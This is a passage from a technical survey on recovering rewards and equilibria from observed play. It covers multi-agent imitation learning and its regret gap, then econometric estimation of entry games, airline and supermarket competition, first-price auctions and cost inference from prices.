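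Over these rounds, the Pearson correlation between the true and recovered payoffs is 0.89, and the Spearman correlation is above 0.99. But with a new partner who always hunts hare, player 1 hunts stag about 1% of the time under the true payoffs and more than 99% of the time under the recovered ones. The correlations are high mainly because both sets of payoffs are higher when the partner hunts stag, which player 1 can't control. The payoff that determines player 1's response to the new partner is wrong by 4.5, but it matters in only 1% of the recorded rounds.

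A more direct test is to train agents on the recovered rewards and see how they behave in new conditions. In single-agent research, *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) evaluates rewards partly by how well they support control in later tasks and partly by whether they distinguish good trajectories from bad ones. For games, the test would also need new opponents. None of the experiments with MA-AIRL, MAMQL and MA-UITD retrained agents on the recovered rewards against new opponents. Lin and colleagues' soccer experiments came closer, since they changed the rules and included a better-informed opponent.

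## Does imitating the agents work when others can react?

MAMQL learned good policies even though its rewards were poor, so an observer may not need rewards at all. Someone who wants a car to drive like the recorded drivers could train it to copy them, which is called *imitation learning*. Behavior cloning and MAGAIL, the method of Song and colleagues, are two examples. Imitation works well for a single agent. In a game, other agents may be able to exploit even a perfect copy of the recorded behavior, because the record doesn't show how the agents would have reacted if one of them had behaved differently.

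### A driver who creeps forward

Suppose driver 1 can either stay behind the line at the crossing or creep forward, and then both drivers choose to stop or go, with the original payoffs. The recorded drivers, usually called *experts*, and their copies have these policies:

| | If driver 1 stays behind the line | If driver 1 creeps forward |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts** | 1 stops, 2 goes | 1 stops, 2 goes |
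| **Copies** | 1 stops, 2 goes | 1 stops, 2 stops |

Driver 1 stays behind the line in every recorded meeting. The experts' behavior is a Nash equilibrium, because driver 2 would go anyway and driver 1 would gain nothing by creeping forward. The copies behave exactly as the experts do in every recorded situation. But the copy of driver 2 brakes when driver 1 creeps forward, so driver 1 can now get 1 instead of 0 by creeping forward and then going.

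Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) distinguish two measures of how well imitation works in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*. The *value gap* is the most that any agent loses when the copies replace the experts and nobody deviates. The *regret gap* is the largest regret of any agent under the copied behavior, minus the largest regret under the experts' behavior. In this example, the value gap is 0 and the regret gap is 1.

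Tang and colleagues study a mediator, such as a navigation app, that recommends actions to agents who may disobey. Let σ be the learned recommendations, σ_E the expert's, and Jᵢ agent i's expected total reward. The gain from a deviation φ is then

Jᵢ(σ, φ) − Jᵢ(σ) = [Jᵢ(σ, φ) − Jᵢ(σ_E, φ)] + [Jᵢ(σ_E, φ) − Jᵢ(σ_E)] + [Jᵢ(σ_E) − Jᵢ(σ)].

The first bracket compares how the copies and the experts respond to a deviating agent. If the deviation leads to new states, the demonstrations contain no information about this difference. The middle bracket is what the deviation would have gained against the experts, and the last is the value agent i loses through imitation. When driver 1 creeps forward and goes, the three brackets are 101, −100 and 0, because the expert driver 2 would have crashed into driver 1, whereas the copy gives way.

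A single agent doesn't have this problem. Its regret is the best possible value minus the value it achieves. The best possible value is the same for the copy and the expert, so it cancels when we subtract one regret from the other, and the regret gap equals the value gap.

Keeping the value gap small is comparatively easy in games too. With an imitation error of ε in a game of H steps, the value gap is at most of order εH² for behavior cloning and εH for a joint version of inverse reinforcement learning. But Tang and colleagues construct a game in which the copies match the experts in every visited state and the regret gap is still H − 2. Both agents get the same rewards in that game, so the deviation behind this gap benefits both. A large regret gap means that the copied behavior is not an equilibrium, but this need not hurt anyone. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games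 with Common Noise* (2026) finds that an agent in a very large population can also earn high rewards while remaining far from a Nash equilibrium.

### Covering the missing states

Tang and colleagues prove that a learner can keep the regret gap small if the demonstrations cover every state, or if the learner can ask an expert about new states. They also assume that no single action changes an agent's expected total reward by more than u. The bound u is small if agents can recover from any mistake and large if a mistake can cause a crash.

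If the experts spend at least a share β of their time in every state, the regret gap for behavior cloning is at most of order εuH/β. The division by β is necessary because a deviating agent might lead the others into a state that is rare in the record, where even a large error barely changes the average. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same bound, so practicing in the environment helps with the value gap but not with the regret gap.

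Tang and colleagues propose an algorithm for each condition:

- *MALICE* needs full coverage. It gives each demonstration a weight equal to how often a deviation would lead to that state, divided by how often the experts visited it. If driver 1 crept forward in 1% of the demonstrations and a deviating driver always would, those demonstrations count 100 times as much. The algorithm then reduces the largest weighted error over all deviations.
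- *BLADES* needs an expert who can answer questions. It simulates every deviation, asks the expert what to do in the states that result, and adds the answers to the training data.

Both algorithms have a regret gap of at most order εuH, without the factor 1/β. For MALICE, the factor disappears partly because ε is now defined as the weighted error, and making that error small still requires enough examples from rare states. Both algorithms also have to consider every deviation. With ten states and two actions, an agent has about a million (2²⁰) deviations, and the number grows exponentially with the number of states. Tang and colleagues leave practical versions to future work.

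### How many demonstrations are enough?

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, calculate how much data behavior cloning needs in two-player zero-sum Markov games. The answer depends on a *concentrability coefficient*, which compares where a deviating player would go with where the experts went. Take a player who best-responds to the copy of the opponent, and let that player meet the expert opponent. For each state, divide the share of time this pair would spend there by the share the two experts spent there. The coefficient C is the largest such ratio for one player plus the largest for the other. With N demonstrations, the Nash gap is at most of order

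C/(1 − γ)² × √(|S||A|/N),

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the larger of the two players' numbers of actions.

If a best response leads to a state the experts never visited, C is infinite. For any algorithm that uses only demonstrations, Freihaut and colleagues construct a game of this kind in which the expected Nash gap is at least 1/(1 − γ), even with unlimited data. Knowing the transition probabilities doesn't help here, although in Tang and colleagues' example it would have let the copies return to states the experts had visited.

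The same paper suggests that behavior cloning should work well when each expert's policy is the only best response to the other's, because a rational player would then stay on the recorded path. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, use a game with three states to show that this condition isn't enough. In the starting state, agent 2 chooses between a state where nobody earns anything and a state where the two play a version of matching pennies that favors agent 1. Agent 2 never chooses matching pennies against the expert, so the demonstrations don't show how often agent 1 would play heads. A copy of agent 1 that gets this frequency wrong gives agent 2 a reason to choose matching pennies.

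The coefficient therefore has to cover best responses to every policy the copies might end up with, and this larger coefficient is called C_max. Any method that uses only demonstrations needs at least on the order of C_max/ε² of them to guarantee a Nash gap of ε. Behavior cloning needs on the order of C_max²/ε², so no other method that uses only demonstrations can improve on its dependence on ε. If C_max is infinite, the Nash gap in some games stays above (H − 1)/60 however much data there is. Freihaut and colleagues add that C_max is difficult to calculate even in a small grid world, so an analyst will rarely know in advance whether copying is safe.

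### Guarantees from the imitation error

*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) studies games with any number of players and any rewards, again with demonstrations only. It shows that the copies form a Nash equilibrium if the experts visit every state and the copies exactly match how often each joint action occurs in each state. Matching only how often each state occurs isn't enough. In one of the paper's games, two agents should choose the same action. Copies that always choose different actions visit each state as often as the experts do, but earn −1 per step instead of an average of ⅔.

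In practice, imitation is never exact. Even if the whole game is known, computing the smallest Nash gap that is possible for a given imitation error is PPAD-hard, so it is as difficult as finding an equilibrium. There is a simple upper bound when every expert plays a *dominant strategy*, one that is best whatever the others do:

Nash gap ≤ 2nε/(1 − γ)²,

where n is the number of agents and ε is the largest average difference between an expert's action probabilities and its copy's. A deviating agent then can't do better than to act like the expert, which mostly leads to familiar states. With two agents, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 4, while the largest possible gap is 20 if rewards lie between −1 and 1.

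For other games, Bergerault and colleagues replace 2nε with 2nε + δ(ε), where δ(ε) is the most that any agent's best response can change when the others' policies change by ε. Unlike the concentrability coefficient, δ never makes the bound infinite, but it can make the bound too large to be useful. At the randomized equilibrium of the original crossing, the slightest change in driver 2's policy can turn driver 1's best response into always going, so δ is close to its maximum of 2. Calculating δ also requires knowing the agents' rewards, which imitation was meant to avoid.

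### Asking the expert

An expert who can answer questions removes the need for coverage. The expert might be a program that solves the game, or a person who can say what they would do in a simulated situation. Freihaut and colleagues give two algorithms in their first paper. *MAIL-BRO* repeatedly computes a best response to each copy, follows it to find the states it reaches, and asks the expert what to do there. It needs a routine that returns best responses, which is hard to provide when the rewards are unknown. *MURMAIL* instead looks for policies that lead to states where the copy and the expert differ most.

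*MAIL-WARM*, from their second paper, separates exploration from imitation. One player follows the expert's policy while the other practices reaching each state in turn, and then they swap roles. Behavior cloning on the resulting data works because the data include the states a deviating player could easily reach.

The number of queries still grows with the number of states. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by describing states and actions with d known features. It assumes a *linear Markov game*, in which an agent's rewards and transition probabilities, averaged over the expert opponent's actions, are linear in these features. The learner can then apply what it sees in one state to similar states. The paper's coefficient C_φ is large when a deviation leads to combinations of features that are rare in the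 demonstrations. C_φ is never larger than C_max and can be finite when C_max is infinite.

The table shows how much expert data each method needs to reach a Nash gap of ε, leaving out other factors such as the length of the game.

| Method | Access to experts | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Demonstrations | C_max²/ε² |
| Behavior cloning with features | Demonstrations | d C_φ²/ε² |
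| MAIL-BRO | Queries, plus a best-response routine | 1/ε⁴ |
| MURMAIL | Queries | 1/ε⁸ |
| MAIL-WARM | Queries | 1/ε² |
| LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC (Viano and colleagues) | Queries | d⁴/ε² |

Halving ε takes 256 times as many queries with MURMAIL but only four times as many with MAIL-WARM.

In a race to a goal on a 3 × 3 grid, Freihaut and colleagues found that behavior cloning's Nash gap stopped falling as data increased, while MURMAIL's and MAIL-WARM's continued to fall. Viano and colleagues used the same game to compare features. Behavior cloning fitted the demonstrations perfectly but still failed with 288 features, one for each combination of state and action, and with 80 features based on relative positions. It succeeded with 262 features from a linear neural network. Good features can make up for missing states, but their number is not a measure of their quality.

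Viano and colleagues also tested a neural-network version, DQN-Explore-BC, on Connect4, where the first player can force a win. The expert was a program that plays perfectly. The table shows how often the learned first player won against an opponent trained to exploit it and against a perfect player with increasing amounts of noise.

| Opponent | Behavior cloning | DQN-Explore-BC |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response | 0% | 21% |
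| Noise level 1 | 0% | 32% |
| Noise level 2 | 5% | 60% |
| Noise level 3 | 21% | 81% |
| Noise level 4 | 40% | 92% |
| Noise level 5 | 54% | 97% |

Behavior cloning won only about half its games against the noisiest opponent, although it had learned from perfect play. Queries helped a lot, but an opponent that adapted to the learned policy still avoided losing in about four out of five games.

### When do recovered rewards help?

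Copying driver 2 doesn't give a basis for choosing between stopping and going once driver 1 has crept forward, but reasoning about rewards can. Suppose the payoffs for stopping and going don't depend on where driver 1 is waiting. The experts' behavior then implies that driver 1 likes a crash no better than waiting, so driver 1 can't gain by creeping forward if driver 2 always goes. The observer can choose this policy without having seen anyone creep forward. An observer who also knew how bad a crash is for driver 1 could choose a gentler policy. If driver 1 would lose 100 in a crash, driver 2 could give way up to 100 times in 101 without driver 1 gaining by creeping forward.

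This reasoning assumes that payoffs in unvisited states can be inferred from those in visited states. If the payoffs after creeping forward could be anything, inverse reinforcement learning lacks the same information that imitation lacks. Features can also help imitation, as in linear Markov games, but they must then capture the long-term value of each action, which is often more complicated than the reward.

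Recovering a reward can even be worse than copying the experts. Tang and colleagues describe a game in which two agents get 1 each if both choose action 1, 2 each if both choose action 2, and nothing otherwise. If the experts always choose action 1, an observer might infer a payoff of 1 for matching on either action. Choosing at random is an equilibrium of this inferred game. In the true game, choosing at random earns each agent 0.75 on average, and either could get 1 by switching to action 2. Agents that copied the experts would choose action 1, earn 1 each and have no regret.

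Learning rewards has a clearer advantage over imitation when the environment changes, as when Freihaut and Ramponi added an obstacle to their grid. When another agent's policy changes, more varied observations may be necessary. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault and colleagues let the leader of a repeated game vary its policy to learn about the follower's reward. After K rounds with d reward features, the leader's policy is within about d/√K of the best one, and no algorithm can improve the dependence on K. The follower doesn't have to answer questions about hypothetical situations, but the leader must be free to experiment.

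## How do economists estimate payoffs when markets have several equilibria?

Economists can rarely experiment on a market the way a leader can experiment on a follower. They usually have only a list of markets and the firms in each, like the Texas hotel data that Waugh and colleagues used. An *entry game* treats such a list as the result of an equilibrium in which each firm enters a market if it can make a profit there, given what its rivals do. Economists can then infer something about firms' profits from their decisions to enter or stay out, without seeing the firms' accounts.

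### Two firms in one town

Suppose a firm that enters a town earns x + ε if it is alone and x − δ + ε if it has a rival, while staying out earns nothing. The economist can observe x, which might depend on the town's population, and wants to estimate δ, the loss from competition. ε is everything else that affects the firm's profit, which the economist cannot observe. For now, both firms know both values of ε, an assumption called *complete information*.

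Suppose x = 0, δ = 1, and each firm's ε is drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 2. Each cell of the table then has probability 1/9 and shows which firms enter in a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium.

| | Firm 2: ε below 0 | Firm 2: ε from 0 to 1 | Firm 2: ε above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: ε below 0** | Neither | Only firm 2 | Only firm 2 |
| **Firm 1: ε from 0 to 1** | Only firm 1 | Either firm alone | Only firm 2 |
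| **Firm 1: ε above 1** | Only firm 1 | Only firm 1 | Both |

In the middle cell, each firm would make a profit if it entered alone and a loss if both entered, so there are two equilibria, each with only one firm entering. The probability that only firm 1 enters is 3/9 if firm 2 gets all of these contested markets, 4/9 if firm 1 does, and in between if they share them.

Economists call such a model *incomplete* because it doesn't give each outcome a single probability. The highest possible probabilities of the four outcomes add up to 10/9, so they can't serve as a likelihood. *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria* (Tamer, 2003) distinguishes incomplete models from incoherent ones, which have no solution for some values of ε. This happens, for example, when firm 1 wants to enter only if firm 2 does, but firm 2 wants to enter only if firm 1 stays out.

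Incompleteness matters because the economist can mistake a rule for dividing contested markets for a difference in payoffs. If δ is the same for both firms, the share of towns with two firms is enough to find it, because ((2 − δ)/3)² = 1/9 gives δ = 1. But suppose competition lowers firm 1's payoff by δ₁ and firm 2's by δ₂. The same share now implies only that (2 − δ₁)(2 − δ₂) = 1. If the firms split the contested markets evenly and δ₁ = δ₂ = 1, only firm 1 enters in 3.5/9 of towns. An economist who doesn't know about the even split can fit both shares equally well by assuming that firm 2 gets every contested market, with δ₁ = 0.75 and δ₂ = 1.2, or that firm 1 does, with the two numbers swapped. Every point on the curve between these two also fits with a suitable split. *Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification* (2019) describes the same trade-off between selection rules and payoffs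 in a similar game.

Assuming that firms settle contested markets by tossing a coin would remove the ambiguity and give δ₁ = δ₂ = 1. Bjorn and Vuong made a similar assumption in 1984, when they modeled couples' decisions about whether to work. The estimate's accuracy depends on the assumption, which the data in this example can't test.

### Counting firms instead of naming them

Exactly one firm enters in 7/9 of towns, whichever firm gets the contested markets. Bresnahan and Reiss (1991) and Berry (1992) therefore modeled the number of firms and ignored their identities. The number has a unique probability distribution, here 1/9, 7/9 and 1/9 for zero, one and two firms, so ordinary maximum likelihood works. Berry applied the idea to airlines and found that profits fall quickly as more airlines enter a route, as Bresnahan and Reiss had found in other markets.

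The economist has to know in advance that each firm's entry lowers the other's profit. If entry raised the other's profit instead, as it might for shops in a mall, the two equilibria in the middle cell could be "both enter" and "neither enters", and the number of firms would not be unique.

With three or more firms, they must also affect each other in the same way. Suppose one large store and two small ones could enter a market. The large store earns 2 alone and 1.2 less for each small rival. A small store earns 1 alone, 0.3 less if the other small store enters, and 1.5 less if the large one does. The large store alone is an equilibrium, because a small store that joined it would lose 0.5. The two small stores together are also an equilibrium, because each earns 0.7 and the large store would lose 0.4 by joining them. So the market can have either one firm or two.

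### Towns where one firm's choice is certain

Tamer's solution is to find a variable that affects one firm's profit but not the other's, which economists call an *exclusion restriction*. For a supermarket chain, it might be the distance to its own warehouse. Let x₁ be firm 1's value of x, with firm 2's fixed at zero. If x₁ is below −2, firm 1 never enters, and firm 2 enters whenever its ε is positive, which happens in 2/3 of towns. If x₁ is above 2, firm 1 always enters, and firm 2 enters in only 1/3 of towns. In both cases firm 2 faces a one-firm decision, so there is only one equilibrium, and the drop from 2/3 to 1/3 gives δ₂ = 1.

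This argument needs towns with extreme values of x₁, and there may be few or none. It also fails if the warehouse affects the rival, for instance by lowering the chain's prices. Less extreme variation still helps, because the bounds on payoffs must hold at every observed value of x₁. Tamer also shows that an estimator that uses the multiple equilibria can be more precise than earlier methods, which avoid them.

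### Bounds on airline competition

Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market structure and multiple equilibria in airline markets*, accept that the data may determine payoffs only up to a set. They make no assumption about how firms choose among pure-strategy equilibria, and the choice can differ from market to market. For every outcome y, such as "Delta and Southwest serve this route", the payoffs must satisfy

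P(y is the only equilibrium) ≤ P(y occurs) ≤ P(y is an equilibrium).

In the two-firm example, these are the bounds of 3/9 and 4/9 on "only firm 1 enters". In larger games, the program draws many values of ε for each candidate set of payoffs and finds all the equilibria for each draw. Each equilibrium outcome counts toward its own upper bound, and also toward its lower bound if it is the only equilibrium. The program then measures how far the observed frequencies lie outside the bounds. It repeats the calculation on random subsamples of markets to work out how large this gap could be by chance, and keeps every candidate set of payoffs whose gap is no larger.

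The data covered 2,742 airport pairs in the United States in the second quarter of 2001. The six players were American Airlines, Delta, United, Southwest, a group of medium-sized airlines and a group of small low-cost carriers. With six players, each route had 64 possible outcomes.

When Ciliberto and Tamer assumed, as Berry had, that all airlines have the same effect on their rivals, 84% of markets had several equilibria, but these differed only in which airlines entered. When they let the effects differ, the number of airlines also varied between equilibria in 52% of markets, so counting firms would not have worked. Assuming equal effects also distorted other estimates. The coefficient on route length was between 4.4 and 7.0 with that assumption and between 0.1 and 1.0 without it.

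The loss from competing with American was between 8.8 and 10.9, and the loss from competing with small low-cost carriers was between 14.6 and 19.6. These numbers have no dollar equivalent, because the data show only whether profits are positive. The effects are easier to interpret as changes in probability. Delta's presence could reduce American's probability of serving a route by up to 33 percentage points, but that of small low-cost carriers by at most 3. An airline also deterred rivals more if it already served many routes from the same airports.

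Ciliberto and Tamer used the estimates to predict what would happen if Congress repealed the Wright Amendment, a law that restricted flights from Dallas Love Field to nearby states. In their preferred model, the probability that a route from Love Field has no service fell by 62 to 65 percentage points. After a partial repeal in 2006, Southwest began selling connecting trips to 43 cities outside the old zone. This supports the direction of the prediction but is weak evidence of its size, which Ciliberto and Tamer worried was too large. The model takes each airline's network as given, but a major change in the law might lead airlines to redesign them. The model also fits individual routes poorly, with the observed outcome among the predicted equilibria in only about a third of markets.

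*Market Structure and Competition in Airline Markets* (Ciliberto, Murry and Tamer, 2021) presents a later model in which airlines choose routes and prices together. Ignoring the airlines' choice of routes biased estimates of how passengers respond to prices.

The separate bounds on each outcome can also be wider than necessary. In the two-firm example, the lower bounds for "only firm 1" and "only firm 2" add up to 6/9, but exactly one firm must enter in 7/9 of towns. To use all the information in a larger game, the economist must also check collections of outcomes. The observed frequency of any collection must be at least the probability that every equilibrium belongs to it. With 64 outcomes there are 2⁶⁴ collections, although many of the resulting conditions are redundant. Galichon and Henry developed this approach in 2011, and *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* (2022) builds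 on it, using logit errors to make the computation easier.

### Estimating how firms select an equilibrium

Bounds on payoffs don't provide a single forecast, because a forecast also requires a rule for selecting an equilibrium. Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010), in *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information*, estimate the rule together with the payoffs. They give each equilibrium π a list of features y(π), such as whether it is in pure strategies and whether it gives the firms the highest total profit. The probability that the firms play π is then

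λ(π) = exp(β · y(π)) / Σ exp(β · y(π′)),

where the sum runs over all equilibria π′ of the game. A positive weight in β means that equilibria with that feature are more likely. The probability of an outcome is its probability in each equilibrium, weighted by λ and averaged over ε, so the model is complete again.

Bajari and colleagues rely on exclusion restrictions like Tamer's to separate β from the payoffs. They also have to find every equilibrium, including those in which firms randomize. On the computers of the time, this could take 20 minutes for a single game with five players and two actions each. Their estimator therefore uses a form of importance sampling, which reweights simulated games as the parameters change instead of solving new ones at every step.

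They applied the method to contractors deciding whether to bid for highway paving projects in California. Contractors cannot legally discuss their bids beforehand, and each project is a separate job of fixed length, so a one-shot game is a reasonable model. An equilibrium was more likely if it maximized total profits, if the product of the firms' payoffs was higher, and if no other equilibrium was better for everyone. Equilibria in which firms randomize were also more likely than otherwise similar ones in pure strategies.

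The last finding is a problem for methods that exclude randomizing. Contested towns in the two-firm example have a third equilibrium, in which each firm enters with a probability equal to the other's ε. If firms always played this equilibrium in contested towns, both would enter in 5/36 of all towns instead of 4/36. An economist who ruled out randomizing and assumed a common δ would estimate δ from this share as 0.88 instead of 1. However, the evidence for randomizing comes from a model with a particular formula for λ, and contractors may select equilibria differently from airlines.

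### When firms know only their own profits

Suppose instead that each firm knows its own ε but not its rival's. If the rival enters with probability p, a firm that enters earns ε − p on average, so it enters if its ε is above p. In equilibrium p = (2 − p)/3, which gives p = ½. Both firms now enter in a quarter of towns, compared with a ninth under complete information. Some regret entering, since two firms with ε = 0.6 both enter and lose 0.4 each.

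Private information makes estimation much easier, because a firm responds only to the probability that its rival enters, and the economist can estimate that from the data. The procedure has two steps:

1. Estimate how often each firm enters in towns with given characteristics.
2. Treat each firm as a single decision-maker facing those probabilities, and find the payoffs that best explain its choices.

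In the example, the first step estimates each firm's probability of entry as ½, and the second solves (2 − δ/2)/3 = ½ to get δ = 1. Neither step requires computing an equilibrium. If ε has the logistic distribution, the second step is an ordinary logit regression that includes the rival's estimated probability of entry. The equations have the same form as those for a logit QRE, with private differences in profit in place of mistakes.

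Magnolfi and Roncoroni (2020), in *Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information*, tried the procedure on Italian supermarkets and got less precise estimates, with larger standard errors, than with a method that estimates the probabilities and payoffs together.

A more serious problem arises if different towns play different equilibria. Let δ = 4 in the example. In one equilibrium, firm 1 enters in 2/3 of cases and firm 2 never does, and in another the roles are reversed. If half the towns play each, an economist who pools them finds that each firm enters a third of the time. In the second step, the economist then assumes that each firm faced a rival that enters a third of the time, which none did. Solving (2 − δ/3)/3 = ⅓ gives δ = 3, which is below the true value of 4.

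If firms played the same equilibrium in every town, their decisions would be independent and both would enter in 1/9 of towns. In the pooled data they never both enter, which is a sign that the equilibrium differs between towns. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a test by De Paula and Tang based on this idea, and another by Otsu, Pesendorfer and Takahashi for whether data from several markets can be pooled. Firms' decisions would also be dependent if both were attracted by something the economist didn't know about, such as a new factory, so a failed test does not prove that there are several equilibria. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2019) show how to tell the two explanations apart, provided that firms' private information is independent and some variables meet an exclusion restriction.

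### When the economist doesn't know what firms know

A wrong assumption about what firms know can bias the estimates as much as a wrong selection rule. Suppose each firm knows only its own ε, so that both enter in a quarter of towns, but the economist assumes complete information. Solving ((2 − δ)/3)² = ¼ gives δ = 0.5, half the true value, because the economist mistakes entries that the firms regret for evidence that competition does little harm. In this case, the share of towns with no firm would reveal the error, but a model with more parameters might fit the data despite the error. *Discrete Games with Flexible Information Structures*, which uses data on grocery stores, also finds that restrictive assumptions about information can lead to misleading predictions.

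Magnolfi and Roncoroni assume only that each firm knows at least its own ε and the distribution of its rivals'. It may know more, and what it knows may differ between firms and markets. To cover all these possibilities at once, they use *Bayes correlated equilibrium*, which Bergemann and Morris introduced in 2013. As with the traffic light, a mediator recommends an action to each player, but this mediator also sees every ε. A Bayes correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution ν of actions and ε that agrees with the true distribution of ε and gives no firm a reason to disobey:

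Σ ν(aᵢ, aⱼ, εᵢ, εⱼ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, aⱼ, εᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, aⱼ, εᵢ)] ≥ 0,

which is the condition for an ordinary correlated equilibrium, except that the sum also runs over the rival's εⱼ and there is a separate inequality for each εᵢ. In the example with δ = 1, a firm obeys a recommendation to enter if the probability that its rival enters too, given the recommendation, is no higher than its own ε.

Bergemann and Morris proved that these equilibria produce exactly the outcomes that can arise when firms have some additional information and play an ordinary equilibrium. A recommendation can stand in for whatever a firm has learned about its rival, because that information matters only through what it leads the firm to do. Economists can therefore use the concept to compute outcomes without assuming that supermarkets actually have a mediator. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2017)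 applies the same result to bidding.

The conditions are linear in ν, so a computer can check whether a candidate set of payoffs fits the observed frequencies. Mixtures of these equilibria are also equilibria, so the check works without knowing the selection rule. For a two-firm game with 50 possible values of ε per firm, one check took Magnolfi and Roncoroni up to 30 seconds. They checked 25,000 candidates, which could have taken about 200 hours on a single processor. The time rises quickly with the number of firms.

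The weaker assumption gives wider bounds. In one of their simulated games, the true loss from competition was 0.5, and they considered values up to 1. When firms had complete information, the bounds were 0.47 and 1, so the data ruled out losses below 0.47 but none of the larger values considered. Observable differences between the firms narrowed the bounds a great deal. In a game with a true loss of 1 and firm-specific variables that took the values −1, 0 and 1, the bounds were 0.82 and 2.19. When those variables took the values −3, 0 and 3, the bounds were 0.88 and 1.06, for the same reason that extreme values help in Tamer's method.

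Real data were less informative. Magnolfi and Roncoroni studied 484 local grocery markets in northern and central Italy, with three types of player. The table shows 95% confidence ranges for the loss each type causes its rivals, where negative values are gains.

| Type of rival | Weak assumptions | Complete information | Private information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperatives | 1.11 to 5.30 | 0.73 to 2.40 | −0.47 to 0.55 |
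| Italian groups | 1.69 to 6.11 | 1.34 to 2.45 | 0.29 to 1.08 |
| French groups | 1.55 to 7.12 | 0.39 to 3.46 | −3.51 to −1.73 |

The ranges in the first column are about two to four times as wide as those under complete information. The private-information model gives the tightest estimates for all three types, but it implies that supermarkets gain from having a French competitor. It also assumes that the firms' values of ε are independent, whereas they are strongly correlated in the estimates from the other two models, so private information may not be the only cause of this implausible result.

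The assumptions also changed the answer to a policy question. Magnolfi and Roncoroni estimated how removing a large mall would affect supermarket entry in eight small markets that had no separate supermarket. Under complete information, the highest possible probability of at least two types of supermarket entering rose by 7 to 40 percentage points. Under weak assumptions, the change ranged from a fall of 42 points to a rise of 24. More data would only partly narrow the predictions. Fixing payoffs at their best-fitting values narrowed the ranges of predicted outcomes by only about 30%, because firms could still know many things and play many equilibria. Assuming that firms know the same things with and without the mall narrowed these ranges by a further 20% on average.

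Another way to get tighter bounds is to assume that the observed market is stable. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) assumes that no firm wants to change its decision after seeing what its rivals did. This rules out the two firms with ε = 0.6 both entering, since either would gain by leaving. The bounds are never wider than those from Bayes correlated equilibrium, but the assumption is doubtful where leaving a market is expensive.

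Economists can also use Bayes correlated equilibrium to study what firms know, and *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents* (2024) develops a test for this. *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure* (2022) extends the concept to games played over time. In these games, a firm's future profits depend on the same unknown behavior as its present profits, so the equilibrium conditions are no longer convex and a linear program is not enough to check them.

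## How are costs and valuations inferred from bids, prices and investment?

A bid or a price gives the economist an equation, as the output choices in Ziani and colleagues' simulation did, whereas an entry decision gives only an inequality. The equation holds because, if the firm chose the best bid or price, a tiny change in either direction would leave its expected profit almost unchanged.

### Values from bids

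In a *first-price auction*, every bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Suppose n bidders have values for the item drawn independently from the same distribution. Each bidder knows only their own value v, and the economist sees only the bids.

Let G(b) be the probability that a given rival bids less than b, and g(b) the density of bids at b. Someone who bids b beats all n − 1 rivals with probability G(b)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected gain is

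(v − b) G(b)ⁿ⁻¹.

A slightly higher bid raises the chance of winning but lowers the gain from winning. At the best bid the two effects cancel:

(n − 1)(v − b) G(b)ⁿ⁻² g(b) = G(b)ⁿ⁻¹.

Solving for v gives

v = b + G(b) / [(n − 1) g(b)].

The economist can estimate every term on the right-hand side of the equation from the bids. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong used this in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions* (2000) to prove that the bids and the number of bidders determine the distribution of values, whatever its shape.

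For example, if two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, each bids half their value in equilibrium. Bids are then spread evenly between 0 and ½, so G(b) = 2b and g(b) = 2. The formula gives v = b + 2b/2 = 2b, which is correct.

With real data, the economist first estimates G and g, then uses the formula to calculate a value for each bid, and finally estimates the distribution of these values. The density g is harder to estimate than G. According to the online textbook *Structural Models of Auctions*, the gap between value and bid is large where there are few bids to estimate it from. *Inference for First-Price Auctions with Guerre, Perrigne, and Vuong's Estimator* (2019) provides a way to calculate the margin of error.

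One can use the estimated values to predict the effect of rules that the seller has never tried. In the example, the seller earns ⅓ on average. A minimum bid of ½ would raise this to 5/12, although the item would go unsold a quarter of the time.

The formula assumes that bidders care only about their average gain. Suppose instead that they dislike risk, and a gain of x is worth √x to them. They then bid two thirds of their value, because losing the auction worries them more than overpaying. The formula would still return 2b, a third more than their true value. The error can't be detected from the bids alone, since risk-neutral bidders with values between 0 and 4/3 would submit exactly the same bids. Data can help if it comes from ascending auctions, where a bidder should stay in until the price reaches their value, whatever their attitude to risk.

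### Costs from prices

Economists use the same reasoning to infer a firm's costs from its prices, but they also have to assume how firms compete. Suppose two firms sell similar products, and each sells

qᵢ = 12 − 2pᵢ + pⱼ

units at prices pᵢ and pⱼ. Both charge 8 and sell 4. If each firm maximizes its own profit, raising its price by a small amount earns it 4 times that amount on its existing sales and loses 2 times that amount in customers, each worth p − c, where c is the cost of producing one more unit. So 4 = 2(p − c), and c is 6. If the firms collude to maximize their joint profit, half of the lost customers only move to the other firm. Then 4 = p − c, and c is 4.

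Both explanations fit the same prices and sales, but a merger would raise the price from 8 to 9 if the firms are competing and would change nothing if they are already colluding.

A real market has many more demand responses to estimate. With 25 brands there are 625, one for the effect of each brand's price on each brand's sales. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995) developed the standard solution, which models demand through the products' characteristics and lets consumers differ in how much they value each one. *Measuring Market Power in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry* (Nevo, 2001) applies a version of it to 25 brands of breakfast cereal in up to 65 American cities over 20 quarters.

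Prices tend to be high when demand is high, which makes consumers look less sensitive to price than they are. Nevo corrected for this by using a brand's prices in other cities in the same region. Those prices reflect shared production costs but not local demand, unless something like a regional advertising campaign shifts demand in several cities at once. Using local cost differences instead gave almost the same estimates.

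If s is the vector of market shares, the firms' first-order conditions give

p − c = Ω⁻¹ s.

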